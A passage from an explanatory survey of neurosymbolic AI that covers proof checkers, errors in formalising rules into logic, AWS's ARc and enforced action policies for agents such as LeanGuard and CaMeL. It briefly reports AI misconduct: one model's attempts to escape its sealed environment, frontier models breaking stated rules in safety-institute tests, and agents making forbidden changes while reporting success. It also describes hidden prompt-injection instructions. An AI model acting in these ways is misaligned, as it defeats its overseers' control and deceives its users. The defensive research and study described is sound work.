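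Valmeekam and colleagues also tried the reverse arrangement, in which GPT-4 drafted a plan and a conventional planning program repaired it. For the blocks, the planner needed an average of 8.9 search steps starting from GPT-4's draft and 15.8 starting from nothing. For deliveries, it needed 51.3 and 77.5. However, the final plans were longer, and the drafts saved no steps with the misleading names.

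A conventional planner can solve the blocks and delivery problems without a language model, and Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledged that this can be orders of magnitude cheaper. They defended LLM-Modulo by arguing that such planners only accept problems written in a restricted formal language, whereas separate checkers for budgets, schedules and other requirements are easier to combine.

Their broader claim that language models can't plan was based on models from 2023 and 2024, which developers hadn't yet trained to reason at length. Today's models can also write their own search programs when a task requires it, as Claude Opus 5 did in Berman's puzzle games.

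### From steering the search to checking its result

In 2024 Google DeepMind also tried a system that reasoned about olympiad problems in ordinary language, without translating them into Lean, and called the results promising. A year later, this approach scored higher than AlphaProof had. The blog post *AlphaProof at the IMO* reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025 and that OpenAI's system did about as well. Both were general language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language, with no symbolic engine choosing or testing their steps along the way.

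Lean had a different role in the proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI published within four hours of each other in November 2026. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of a huge number of products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut, so a computer can calculate the determinant quickly even for large tables. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

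The new proofs confirm this. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that any method built from additions and multiplications needs a number of steps that grows faster than n², n¹⁰⁰ or any other polynomial in the table's size, n. Anthropic's proof gives a somewhat higher minimum number of steps than OpenAI's. Both appear to compress the calculation in some way and then use diagonalisation, which constructs an object that differs from every item on a list.

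A Claude model found Anthropic's proof that VP≠VNP, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean, according to 张's article in a Chinese science newspaper, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026). The paper has 70 pages and its Lean version has 73,000 lines, while OpenAI's Lean version has 440,000, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). The proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge obtained with Anthropic models the same month is much longer. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives its length as 17.4 million lines of Lean, and hardly anyone could check that much by reading it.

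OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture followed on 24 November. The conjecture is about how many edges you may have to follow to get from one corner of a flat-sided shape to another, in any number of dimensions. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that this distance never exceeds the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. A cube has six faces and three dimensions, which gives a limit of three, and its opposite corners are three edges apart.

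Huiberts recounts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded Hirsch's limit by only 5 per cent. Mathematicians then asked whether a higher limit would hold if it were a polynomial in the polytope's dimension and number of facets. An internal OpenAI model proved that no such limit holds. The question matters for the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimisation problems, because the method moves from corner to corner along a polytope's edges.

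In AlphaGeometry, the guide chose the direction of the argument and the engine carried out the deductions. In the work on VP ≠ VNP, the model did both. Lean was needed to check the finished proof, although the models may also have used it along the way. As Sutton would expect, learned judgement has replaced hand-written advice on where to search. But the exact checker has become more important, because models now produce proofs faster than people can read them.

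### What a checker leaves open

A checker limits which results a system accepts. If a proof passes, people can rely on the theorem as stated in Lean, however the model found the proof (though that statement may not be the one they intended). But the checker doesn't give them control over which ideas the model pursues or how it presents them.

A proof can be valid but very hard for people to understand. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once, including a Lean-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important statement about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, calls the paper "impossible to read" without AI help and its central construction "some alien craziness". She suspects that a more natural proof might exist.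 Lean would accept either proof, since it checks only whether the steps are valid.

Outsiders may not know how much control people had over the search. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much computing time the model used, what it was asked to do or how much researchers steered it. These details don't affect whether the proof is correct, but they matter to anyone who wants to know whether the same approach would work on another problem, or what it would cost.

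A checker also can't guarantee that the system will find an answer, or that it will find one within a given time. LLM-Modulo's plans are sound if its checkers are sound, but whether it finds a valid plan when one exists depends on the model. GPT-4o still had no valid plan for 60 per cent of the city trips after ten rounds. Such a failure alone doesn't show whether a valid plan exists. AlphaProof left two combinatorics problems unsolved in 2024, although both had solutions.

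For some kinds of reasoning, no method can guarantee an answer in every case. Kambhampati and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic, which can express claims about "all" or "some" objects. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if one exists, but otherwise it may run forever. Somebody has to decide when to stop the search, and the checker doesn't help with that.

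In most current agents, the language model itself makes many of the decisions about what to do next. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) describes a common design in which the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one. Upreti and colleagues find that such agents usually lack a separate layer that monitors the whole run and changes course when it is going badly. Retry loops come closest, but they tend to repair one answer at a time. They also cite tests of 16 models in which the models' knowledge of their own abilities often did not carry over to new tasks or change with feedback. A model may even have an internal signal that it is likely to be wrong and still not use it to choose a different action.

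Soar had a simple version of this layer that automatically opened a subproblem when Soar reached an impasse. A harness can impose a cruder version by limiting time, money or the number of attempts. Upreti and colleagues suggest adding symbolic verifiers that monitor an agent throughout its run, but their paper proposes ways to measure the problem and doesn't test the verifiers.

Checking only the result is fairly safe in mathematics because a failed attempt at a proof has no effect on anything else. It is riskier for an agent with access to a computer or a bank account, since the steps it tries may themselves be actions. For example, checking only the final game score would have missed GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to escape its sealed environment in Berman's experiment. To prevent such actions, the harness has to check each proposed action before carrying it out.

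People can influence the search more indirectly by using a checker in training. AlphaProof learned from the proofs that Lean accepted, so it became more likely to choose steps that had led to valid proofs. Kambhampati and colleagues likewise suggest training models on plans that have passed their checkers. This can make a model a better guide, but it only changes how likely each step is and doesn't rule any out.

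### Where no exact checker exists

Even in mathematics, a checker is useful only if somebody writes the proof in a form it can test and then runs the check. Many of the results OpenAI released in October had no Lean version, and according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the company warned that some of these "could have issues". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Smooth 4D Poincaré Conjecture* that in December OpenAI posted a disproof of that conjecture, a famous problem about the shapes of spaces, together with a formal proof that nobody had run. Until somebody runs it, readers have to judge the 177-page argument themselves.

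Experts can do this for some results. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song used GPT-6.2 Astra to find a faster method for connecting all the points of a network at the lowest total cost. By their account, which Aaronson quotes, the AI generated the main ideas, and the three researchers then verified and simplified them. One paper took three specialists, so this approach seems unlikely to keep up with hundreds of results at a time.

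Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, asks who certifies the final answer when a person repeatedly prompts a model to improve its work. If the person already knows the answer, they may guide the model towards it without noticing and credit the model with reasoning that was partly their own. If they don't know the answer, they can't tell when to stop prompting.

The model could also check its own work, but in an early experiment this made the answers worse. GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. Kambhampati and colleagues report that it was no better at recognising correct colourings than at producing them. When it criticised its own answers, it sometimes rejected a correct one and ended with a wrong one. A few lines of code can check a colouring exactly. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may check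 their work much better, but their judgements are still predictions by the same kind of network that produced the answer.

Many tasks fall between these extremes, because a program can check some requirements and not others. LLM-Modulo separates hard requirements, such as a budget, from soft ones, such as style, which a language model may judge. Kambhampati and colleagues compare the result to planning a space mission, where each specialist can only confirm that they have no objection from their own point of view. A language model can also help write the checkers. GPT-4-Turbo wrote some for travel planning that, after small corrections, worked as well as the existing ones. Gundawar and colleagues could establish this because they already had correct checkers for comparison. For a new task, somebody would first have to work out what a correct checker should accept.

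## Is a logical conclusion reliable when a language model wrote the premises?

When Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3 in 2023 to translate a question into CycL, the formal language of Cyc, the result at first amazed the Cyc team. The formula looked like real CycL and correctly replaced "the capital of France" with Paris. But it had the date, instead of a person, touching a blue object, it left out the "you" in the question, and several of its relations had wrong names or the wrong number of parts. In a *Nature* article, Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, called the output "absolutely garbage" and said that with translations like that, "you might as well just not have the neurosymbolic system".

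A valid deduction guarantees a true conclusion only if the premises are true. Software can catch some of the errors made in formalisation, which means turning a statement in ordinary language into logic or code. Cyc can reject a relation that doesn't exist, and a rule that only physical things can touch would catch a formula in which a date touches something. But if GPT-3 had written the wrong year in an otherwise correct formula, these checks would have missed it, and the inference engine would have answered the wrong question without any fault in its logic.

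Some mistranslations are much harder to spot than a wrong year. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) describes a safety rule from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, that requires every method, or operation, of a web interface to have logging switched on. Claude Opus 4.6 translated the rule ten times, and the translations had four different meanings. The most common meaning, shared by four translations, was "if the interface has any methods, each one has logging". Another three translations meant "the interface has at least one method, and each one has logging".

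These two versions differ only when an interface has no methods configured. In logic, a statement about every member of an empty set is true, so a checker using the first version would approve an interface with no methods and no logging. Its proof would be valid, even though AWS treats that configuration as a violation.

### What a stricter checker can't fix

Suppose a language model answers 1,000 requests and gets 700 right. A checker accepts 95 per cent of the right answers and 5 per cent of the wrong ones, so it accepts 665 right answers and 15 wrong ones. Of these 680 accepted answers, 2.2 per cent are wrong, compared with 30 per cent before checking.

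This calculation assumes that the checker's specification matches what the user wanted. Now suppose that 10 per cent of specifications misstate the request, independently of everything else, and that any answer accepted under a misstated specification is wrong. The share of accepted answers that are right is then:

0.90 × 0.978 ≈ 0.88

About 12 per cent of accepted answers are wrong. Even a perfect checker would only reduce this to 10 per cent, because it would enforce misstated specifications as strictly as correct ones. Keeping the original checker but reducing misstated specifications to 2 per cent would lower the share of wrong answers to about 4 per cent.

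Real systems may do better than this, because a misstated specification often still leads to the right verdict. The faulty logging rule, for example, goes wrong only for interfaces without methods. Real systems may also do worse, because the errors may not be independent. If the same model answers the request and writes the specification, it may misread the request the same way both times, and the checker will then accept the wrong answer.

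### How well models translate

Narsese is the formal language of NARS, a reasoning system that uses the logic NAL. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,000 reasoning problems in English, each with a version in logic and a Narsese program. The task is to label a claim as true, false or uncertain, and the hardest problems take six to nine reasoning steps. In one problem, Jasiah values creativity and loves drawings, and anyone who does both is artistic. The claim is that Jasiah is not innovative. The right label is "uncertain", because no premise mentions innovation.

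In the full design, a language model translates the English into logic, a rule-based program turns the logic into Narsese, and a NARS engine runs the Narsese. Gabriel and Wang kept a problem only if the engine's answer matched the known label. They give no scores for any language model's translations. The one model they trained, based on Microsoft's small Phi-2, chooses a label without writing any logic. They describe its behaviour in pilot experiments only as "encouraging".

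A wrong translation can also produce the correct label. The rule-based program turns "if A, then B or C" into two rules, "if A, then B" and "if A, then C". For example, "a humming grinder has a broken motor or a jammed blade" would become a rule that it has both. Gabriel and Wang acknowledge that this strengthens the original statement. Their filter removes a problem if the change leads to the wrong label, but keeps it if the change doesn't affect the label. "Uncertain" is especially easy to get by accident, because it is also the label when the engine returns no answer. A translation of the Jasiah problem that lost every premise would still get the correct label.

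*NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for writing rules in Soar. The task is a set of 100 puzzles about measuring water with unmarked jugs. For example, to get 1 litre using a 3-litre and a 5-litre jug, you can fill the small jug and empty it into the large one, then refill the small jug and pour until the large one is full. The large jug has room for only 2 more litres, so 1 litre stays in the small jug.

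NL2GenSym gives a language model reference material on Soar and examples of rules that have worked. The model writes rules, and Soar runs them. NL2GenSym then calls a language model again to read the record of the run and suggest improvements, and the cycle repeats.

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro or Qwen Max, without an example | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with one example | 55% |
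| Qwen Max, with one example | 66% |
| Simple hand-written rules | 84% |
| NL2GenSym with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model | 86% |
| NL2GenSym with Qwen Max | 91% |

The criticism step mattered most. Without it, the success rate fell by 23 percentage points. The hand-written rules are a weak baseline because Yuan and colleagues deliberately kept them basic. These rules solved every puzzle except some of the hardest, where they exceeded the limit of 500,000 decision cycles. They averaged about 27,000 cycles on the puzzles they solved, while the rules from NL2GenSym needed 14 to 16. Some of the generated rules saved time by preventing Soar from returning to a state it had already visited.

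Running the rules gives useful feedback here because a program can test exactly whether a jug holds 1 litre. But reaching the target doesn't prove that the rules describe the puzzle correctly, since a faulty rule that let the 3-litre jug hold 4 litres might reach it too. Yuan and colleagues also note that real problems, unlike their puzzles, are often described ambiguously.

A stricter test compares each translation with a correct one. Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, using FOLIO, a set of logic problems in English. They counted a translation as correct only if a solver (a program that decides whether logical statements can be true together) found it equivalent to the reference translation. Five small open models got between 4.2 and 42.7 per cent right on the first attempt. Training one of them, Qwen2.5-7B,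 on selected translations from the larger Claude Sonnet 3.7 raised its score from 15.6 to 44.1 per cent.

Acar and Goldweber cite a 2022 experiment in which models correctly formalised 25.3 per cent of mathematics competition problems, and a 2025 result of up to 45.1 per cent for undergraduate mathematics. These figures are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, which have translated entire research proofs into Lean. Formalisations are also easier to check in mathematics than in most other subjects. Lean checks the proof, so people only have to compare the theorem's statement and definitions with what they meant, and these are usually far shorter than the proof.

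How well a rule translates into logic also depends on what the rule is about. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts the facts of a case and a logic program applies the policy. This improved performance considerably on objective policies and used far fewer tokens. On subjective policies, such as a ban on messages intended to cause harm, errors in extracting the facts limited the benefit. The logic program can apply such a ban exactly, but only after the model has judged what the sender intended.

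### Amazon's automated reasoning checks

Since August 2025, AWS has sold a service that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. An, Bayless and colleagues describe the system, ARc, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. First, a language model translates the policy into logical rules, which people can review. Then, for each answer, language models translate its premises and conclusion into logic, and a solver checks whether the rules and premises prove the conclusion, contradict it, or do neither.

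In one example, a park charges $50, or 75 per cent of that in the low season. Visitors over 65 get 40 per cent off but pay a $10 fee for the discount. They can also pay up to half the price with credits, which cost $0.60 each and are worth $1, but then the senior discount is only 25 per cent. A tax of 10 per cent applies to "the final expense". A chatbot says that a senior with $35.40 can't get in during the low season, because the total without credits is $35.75. ARc found that the senior can get in by using 15 credits. The price is then $38.125, but the visitor pays only $9 for the credits and $23.125 in cash, which comes to about $35.34 with tax. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 had both accepted the chatbot's "no" as correct.

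But ARc's result depends on taking "the final expense" to mean what the visitor actually spends. If the park charges the tax on the $38.125 price instead, the same visit costs about $35.94 and the chatbot's answer is correct. The solver can do either calculation correctly, but it can't determine which one the park intended.

An and colleagues tested ARc on 563 answers to questions about policy documents, of which 377 were correct. They made most of the 186 incorrect answers by altering correct ones, for instance by deleting a necessary condition. They ran ARc on each answer three times, which gave 1,689 decisions. Nobody had reviewed the formalised policies.

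| Method | Correct answers approved | Approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations must agree | 14.9% | 10 of 179 (5.6%) |
| ARc, two of three must agree | 16.9% | 14 of 205 (6.8%) |
| ARc, one translation | 28.0% | 27 of 344 (7.8%) |
| LINC, an earlier hybrid system | 6.6% | 1 of 76 (1.3%) |
| Three language-model judges must agree | 32.4% | 30 of 396 (7.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended reasoning | 55.0% | 49 of 671 (7.3%) |

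An and colleagues report 99.4 per cent "soundness" for the strictest version of ARc, meaning that only 10 of all 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals. This is different from soundness in logic, and a system that never approved anything would score 100 per cent. They acknowledge that a system can raise its score by withholding approvals, and they also report the share of correct answers that were approved. They chose the measure because companies want to know how often a request will lead to a wrong approval. The last column of the table is more useful to a customer who has just received an approval, because it shows that about one approval in 18 was wrong.

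AWS's advertising is harder to reconcile with these results. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". On this test, the strictest version failed to approve 85 per cent of the correct responses. Its accuracy in the usual sense (the share of all decisions that were right) was 42.4 per cent.

ARc had a somewhat lower share of wrong approvals than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did as a judge, but it approved far fewer correct answers. Unlike the judge, ARc provides the rules and premises behind each verdict. It can also send an example like the one with the park credits back to the chatbot. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of such feedback raised the share of answers that ARc approved from 9 to 46 per cent. Because this figure counts ARc's own approvals, it doesn't show how many of the revised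 answers were right.

### Comparing several translations

One remedy is to translate each statement several times and trust the result only if the versions agree. ARc uses three language models for this, and a solver checks whether their formulas are equivalent, since formulas that look different can mean the same thing. If three translators each make mistakes independently in 10 per cent of cases, all three will be wrong in only 0.1 per cent. But if half of each translator's mistakes come from wording that all three misread in the same way, nearly 6 per cent of the translations they agree on are wrong, and adding more translators of the same kind barely helps.

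The results for ARc look more like the second case. Requiring three matching translations instead of one lowered the share of wrong approvals only from 7.8 to 5.6 per cent, while the share of correct answers approved fell by almost half. One possible reason is that all three translators worked with the same formalised policy, so their agreement can't reveal an error in it. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-14B got 42.7 per cent of the FOLIO translations right on its first attempt, and nine further attempts produced no more correct translations.

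Choosing the most common translation can be unsafe when the translations differ, as with the logging rule. Acar and Goldweber also tested this on 64 other rules for cloud systems, which they checked by setting up AWS configurations that obeyed or broke each rule. All the translations were equivalent for 44 rules. For five of the other 20, the most common translation allowed a violation. Hou and colleagues likewise found that the largest group of matching translations becomes less reliable as the translations spread more evenly over several meanings.

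Acar and Goldweber instead sort the translations by strength. One version is stronger than another if it rules out everything the other does and more. A solver can determine this order exactly. The method starts with the strongest versions and considers weaker ones step by step. At each step, a language model judges whether the extra cases the weaker version allows still satisfy the original rule. For the logging rule, the extra case is an interface with no methods. The model rejects this case, so the method keeps the stronger version.

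Asking the model about one difference between the translations at a time avoided violations in all 20 disputed cases, although two of the chosen versions were stricter than necessary. When the same model judged each translation as a whole, it chose an unsafe version in five cases and rejected every version in another six. Narrow questions seem easier for the model to answer correctly. But in a larger test with 152 disputed statements, Acar and Goldweber confirmed three unsafe choices, and they inspected only the cases that a language model had flagged. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the translations, answered the questions and flagged the suspicious cases, so it could repeat the same misreading at all three stages.

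Whether the stricter version of a rule is safer depends on how the system uses it. If the system uses the rule to block bad configurations, a version that is too strict causes inconvenience but no violations. If the system uses the rule as a premise, the version that assumes less is safer. For example, an inference engine that takes the strict logging rule as a fact would conclude that every interface has at least one method.

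### Bringing in a person

Another remedy is to translate the logic back into ordinary language and have a person confirm it. ARc does this with fixed templates such as "if … then …", because a language model might hide an error while paraphrasing the rule. This works best for short policies. ARc produced 1,467 rules with 1,968 variables from one 274-page document, and errors can come from how the rules interact. A reader may also approve a single faulty rule. For example, "If the interface has any methods, each one has logging" sounds like a fair restatement of the original, and few people would think of an interface with no methods.

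Test cases can expose such gaps. The user writes some situations and the verdict each should receive, and any mismatch points to an error. ARc's solver can also generate situations that the rules allow, including ones the user might not have thought of, but a person still has to know the right verdict for each. *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers* proposes having the language model write the examples and a solver test the formal version against them. This saves work, but if the model misinterprets the problem, its examples may contain the same mistake. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), which applies similar methods to computer programs, also uses test suites and user review. It doesn't call the result end-to-end verification, because nobody has formally proved all of the translations correct.

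In one case study, An and colleagues tested ARc's version of the airline Ryanair's refund policy before and after a person revised it. On 62 test questions, wrong approvals fell from two to none, and the share of correct answers approved rose from 25 to 45.5 per cent. The revision took several hours, which included connecting rules with exceptions elsewhere in the document. For example, the policy first rules out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but later allows them for passengers who were denied boarding. ARc had treated both rules as absolute, so it classified the case of a passenger denied boarding as impossible. The study is small, and the reviser had already used some of the test questions; only about a third were held back.

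Some questions can only be settled by asking whoever wrote the policy. Ryanair's policy offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight can claim it. Acar and Goldweber's method can help to find the right question, because it produces a formula for exactly the situations in which the translations leave the verdict open. For the logging rule, the question is whether an interface with no methods should pass. Acar and Goldweber haven't yet tested how well such questions work with users. The method also depends on at least one translation containing the right reading, because if all ten share the same mistake, it finds no disagreement to ask about.

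Facts can also be missing from the formal vocabulary. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, ARc may approve the statement. Every translator would leave out the word "fake", because the vocabulary cannot express it.

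### Correct symbols and poor reasoning

Conversely, a system can reason unreliably from accurate symbols. Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, studied this with small neural networks, not language models, on picture puzzles similar to Sudoku. Researchers have often assumed that a system that learns symbol grounding well, such as linking an image of a 3 to the symbol "3", will also be able to combine the symbols in new ways.

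Shahid and Rothe tested whether networks could generalise to digits that hadn't appeared as clues in training, new rules such as arithmetic constraints, and puzzles that needed longer chains of familiar rules. A network trained only for grounding failed. One trained on both grounding and step-by-step reasoning did much better, and also outperformed one trained on reasoning without grounding.

This supports the view that neural and symbolic parts don't automatically make up for each other's weaknesses, although some of the full system's advantage may come from its extra steps. The network trained only for grounding had to go from the picture to the finished solution in a single step, while the full system could refine its answer over many steps and received feedback on each. The finding also applies to systems that have to learn how to reason. In ARc, a conventional solver does the reasoning,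 so errors are more likely to come from the translation.

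## Do written rules make an agent's behaviour more predictable?

ARc checks what a chatbot tells a customer. When an agent can also pay refunds or cancel bookings, its actions matter at least as much as its answers, and a program can check each action against written rules before the agent takes it.

### Rules in a prompt and rules in a program

The simplest way to give an agent rules is to write them in its prompt. The model processes them as text, along with the rest of its input. It may misread a rule, overlook one in a long document, or break one that it has identified. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found examples of the last problem in its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts an action as cheating if it is outside the permitted scope or the rules explicitly prohibit it. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier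 AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

With an enforced rule, the model proposes an action in a fixed format, a program checks it against a policy, and the harness carries out the action only if the policy permits it. Given the same action and data, the program always returns the same result, whatever text led the model to propose the action.

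In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested what enforcing rules adds to stating them in a prompt, using 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks. The agent had the airline's policy in its prompt, but the booking tools accepted any correctly formatted request. With GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, 78 per cent of the failures left a wrong entry in the database without an error message. An agent could cancel a non-refundable ticket this way and report that it had completed the task.

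Reddy and colleagues then added four checks. Before a cancellation, one of them looks up the fare, the timing, the insurance and whether the passenger has already flown part of the journey. The success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a larger repeat of the experiment gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts, a more direct sign of predictability, rose from 8 to 26 per cent. In one task, the customer makes false claims to get a cancellation. Agents with the checks handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, and agents without them in at most one of 16, because the check reads the booking record instead of relying on what the customer says.

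The same checks raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, although Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat that experiment. The newer model still proposed forbidden changes often enough for the checks to improve its results.

### What enforcement guarantees

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a stricter system in the proof language Lean. Its policies contain permits, requirements and prohibitions, and it allows an action only if four conditions hold:

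- at least one permit covers the action;
- the action meets every requirement that applies to it;
- no prohibition applies to it;
- no rule produces an error, for example because data is missing.

The last condition means that LeanGuard blocks an action when it can't tell whether the action is allowed. Reddy and colleagues instead let an action go ahead if one of their checks crashes. This prevents a programming error from blocking valid requests, but it also means the guarantee doesn't hold when a check crashes.

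LeanGuard takes its facts from the database and a record of earlier events, so a model can't satisfy a rule by writing that the customer has agreed. The program looks for a recorded confirmation of that exact action. The confirmation can still be wrong. In the experiments, another model call stood in for the customer's confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly.

Sankar and colleagues proved that whenever their program allows an action, the action satisfies the formal meaning of the policy. The agent therefore can't make a change that the policy forbids, whether or not the model is trustworthy, provided that the data reflects the real state of the system and that every action with consequences passes through the checker. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, adds that the system must carry out exactly the action it checked. *If Agents Were Angels,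 No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) makes a similar list of what people using such a design have to trust, which includes the platform, the software that connects it to the company's data, and whoever sets the data policy.

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five small and medium-sized Qwen models on customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. The agents made at least 33 forbidden changes in 28 conversations without LeanGuard, and none with it. The share of tasks they completed fell from 72.7 to 68.9 per cent when LeanGuard only refused an action. When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, they completed 70.9 per cent, and the difference from the original figure could be due to chance.

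The guarantee covers only the actions that a rule describes. Suppose the online shop's program blocks any single refund above $500 unless a member of staff approves it. If the agent pays three refunds of $200 for the same order, the program allows each one, and the shop refunds $600 without approval. The code has worked correctly, but the owner wanted to limit the total.

A better rule takes earlier payments into account. The program can require approval whenever a new refund would bring the total refunded for an order above $500. The first two refunds bring the total to $400, and the third would bring it to $600, so it goes to staff. LeanGuard can express rules about earlier events, and it records each action before carrying it out, so a payment with an unknown outcome still counts. But the new rule looks at each order separately. If the owner also wants to limit refunds per customer or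 per day, somebody has to think of that and write another rule.

Even a complete set of limits on an agent's actions doesn't determine which permitted action it will choose, or restrict what it writes to customers. LeanGuard checks only tool calls, so it couldn't stop attacks that did harm through the text of a reply. In customer-service and travel tests, these attacks succeeded in 30.2 per cent of cases with LeanGuard and 41 per cent without it.

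### CaMeL fixes the plan before reading the data

Prompt injection, a risk that OmegaClaw's developers warn about, is hard to prevent with rules about single actions. Sending an email may be what the user wants, or it may result from an instruction that somebody hid in a document. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, therefore keeps documents that might contain such instructions away from the model that plans the work.

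Suppose a member of the shop's staff asks an agent to send a repair report to the address in a customer's latest message. CaMeL would handle this in four steps:

1. A planning model reads only the request and writes a short program: find the message, extract the address, find the report and send it.
2. An interpreter runs the program. To extract the address, it calls a second model, which can read the message but can't use any tools.
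3. The interpreter labels each value with its origin. The address comes from the customer's message and the report from the shop's files, and anything the program computes from them inherits their labels.
4. Before the report goes out, a policy check uses the labels to decide whether this file may go to an address from this source.

Hidden text in the message can't add a new step, such as a payment, because the program was written before any model read the message. It might still cause the second model to return a wrong address, so CaMeL also needs the labels and the policy check. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports reruns of CaMeL with and without these checks. Some attacks succeeded without the checks, so a fixed plan wasn't enough by itself. Every attack failed when the checks were on, but so many ordinary tasks also failed that the agent became far less useful.

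The planning model also has to write code for handling a tool's output before it has seen any, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output and adapt. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL performed reasonably on two sets of tests only after people had added a description of the output format to every tool. Adding these descriptions is a modest job that people have to do once for each set of tools.

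CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) timed it on 200 test cases, where it averaged 81.7 seconds, compared with 6.3 seconds for an agent without a defence. Most of the extra time went on repeated model calls to write code. ToolFence's own design took 10.3 seconds, because a fixed program approves expected actions and a model reviews only the others. Decisions about unexpected actions therefore depend on a model's judgement.

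The overhead can be higher still when an agent operates an ordinary computer by looking at the screen. On 17 such tasks in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the models wrote 13,120 tokens without a defence and 456,105 with CaMeL. The planner had to write long plans in advance to cover the different screens that might appear. These figures may overstate the difference, because the agent with CaMeL had up to five attempts at each task.

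*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that labels tracking where data came from can get lost when models paraphrase and combine what they read. Treating everything derived from an untrusted source as untrusted would be safer, but it could block much of an agent's useful work.

Somebody also has to decide which sources the agent should trust, and the answer depends on the task. In an example from *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), a user asks an agent to find a software project in a Reddit thread and download it. To do this, the agent has to rely on content that would be untrusted in another setting. If the user instead asks for an email from a particular person, the agent has to accept the sender but not necessarily what the email says.

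### An agent whose behaviour is a program

CaMeL writes a new program for each request. ABCAgent, which Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior as Code*, developed, keeps its programs and reuses them:

1. A language model writes a program for the first task of a certain kind, with blanks for the details that may change. To answer whether 1995 was 30 years ago, for instance, the program would take any year and any number of years.
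2. The model also invents variants of the task, and ABCAgent runs the program on them. If the result doesn't change as it should, ABCAgent rejects the program.
3. When a similar task comes up, ABCAgent fills in the new details and runs the program again. It asks the model to revise the program only if this fails.

A program can call a language model for jobs that are hard to code, so its results may vary, but ordinary code keeps track of the steps, loops and stored values. Most agents leave that tracking to the model.

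Qi and colleagues compared ABCAgent with an ordinary agent that used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in Claude Code. For the two customer-service tests, the table shows the share of tasks each agent completed in all four attempts.

| Test | Ordinary agent | ABCAgent | ABCAgent's cost relative to the ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| General research questions | 76.4% | 72.7% | 1.11 |
| Variants of those questions | 59.5% | 57.1% | 0.81 |
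| One-off web tasks | 84.9% | 62.4% | 2.44 |
| Web tasks with loops and conditions | 58.3% | 64.3% | 0.98 |
| School mathematics with varied names and numbers | 97.3% | 98.3% | 0.14 |
| Telecoms customer service | 47.4% | 71.9% | 0.08 |
| Airline customer service | 58.0% | 60.0% | 0.18 |

ABCAgent had a clearly higher success rate only in mathematics and telecoms. It solved 92.6 per cent of the mathematics problems by reusing a program, which explains most of the saving. On one-off web tasks it had nothing to reuse, so it had to write a new program for each task and used it only once. Many of its failures on these tasks ended on the wrong page, for example with an order left unconfirmed.

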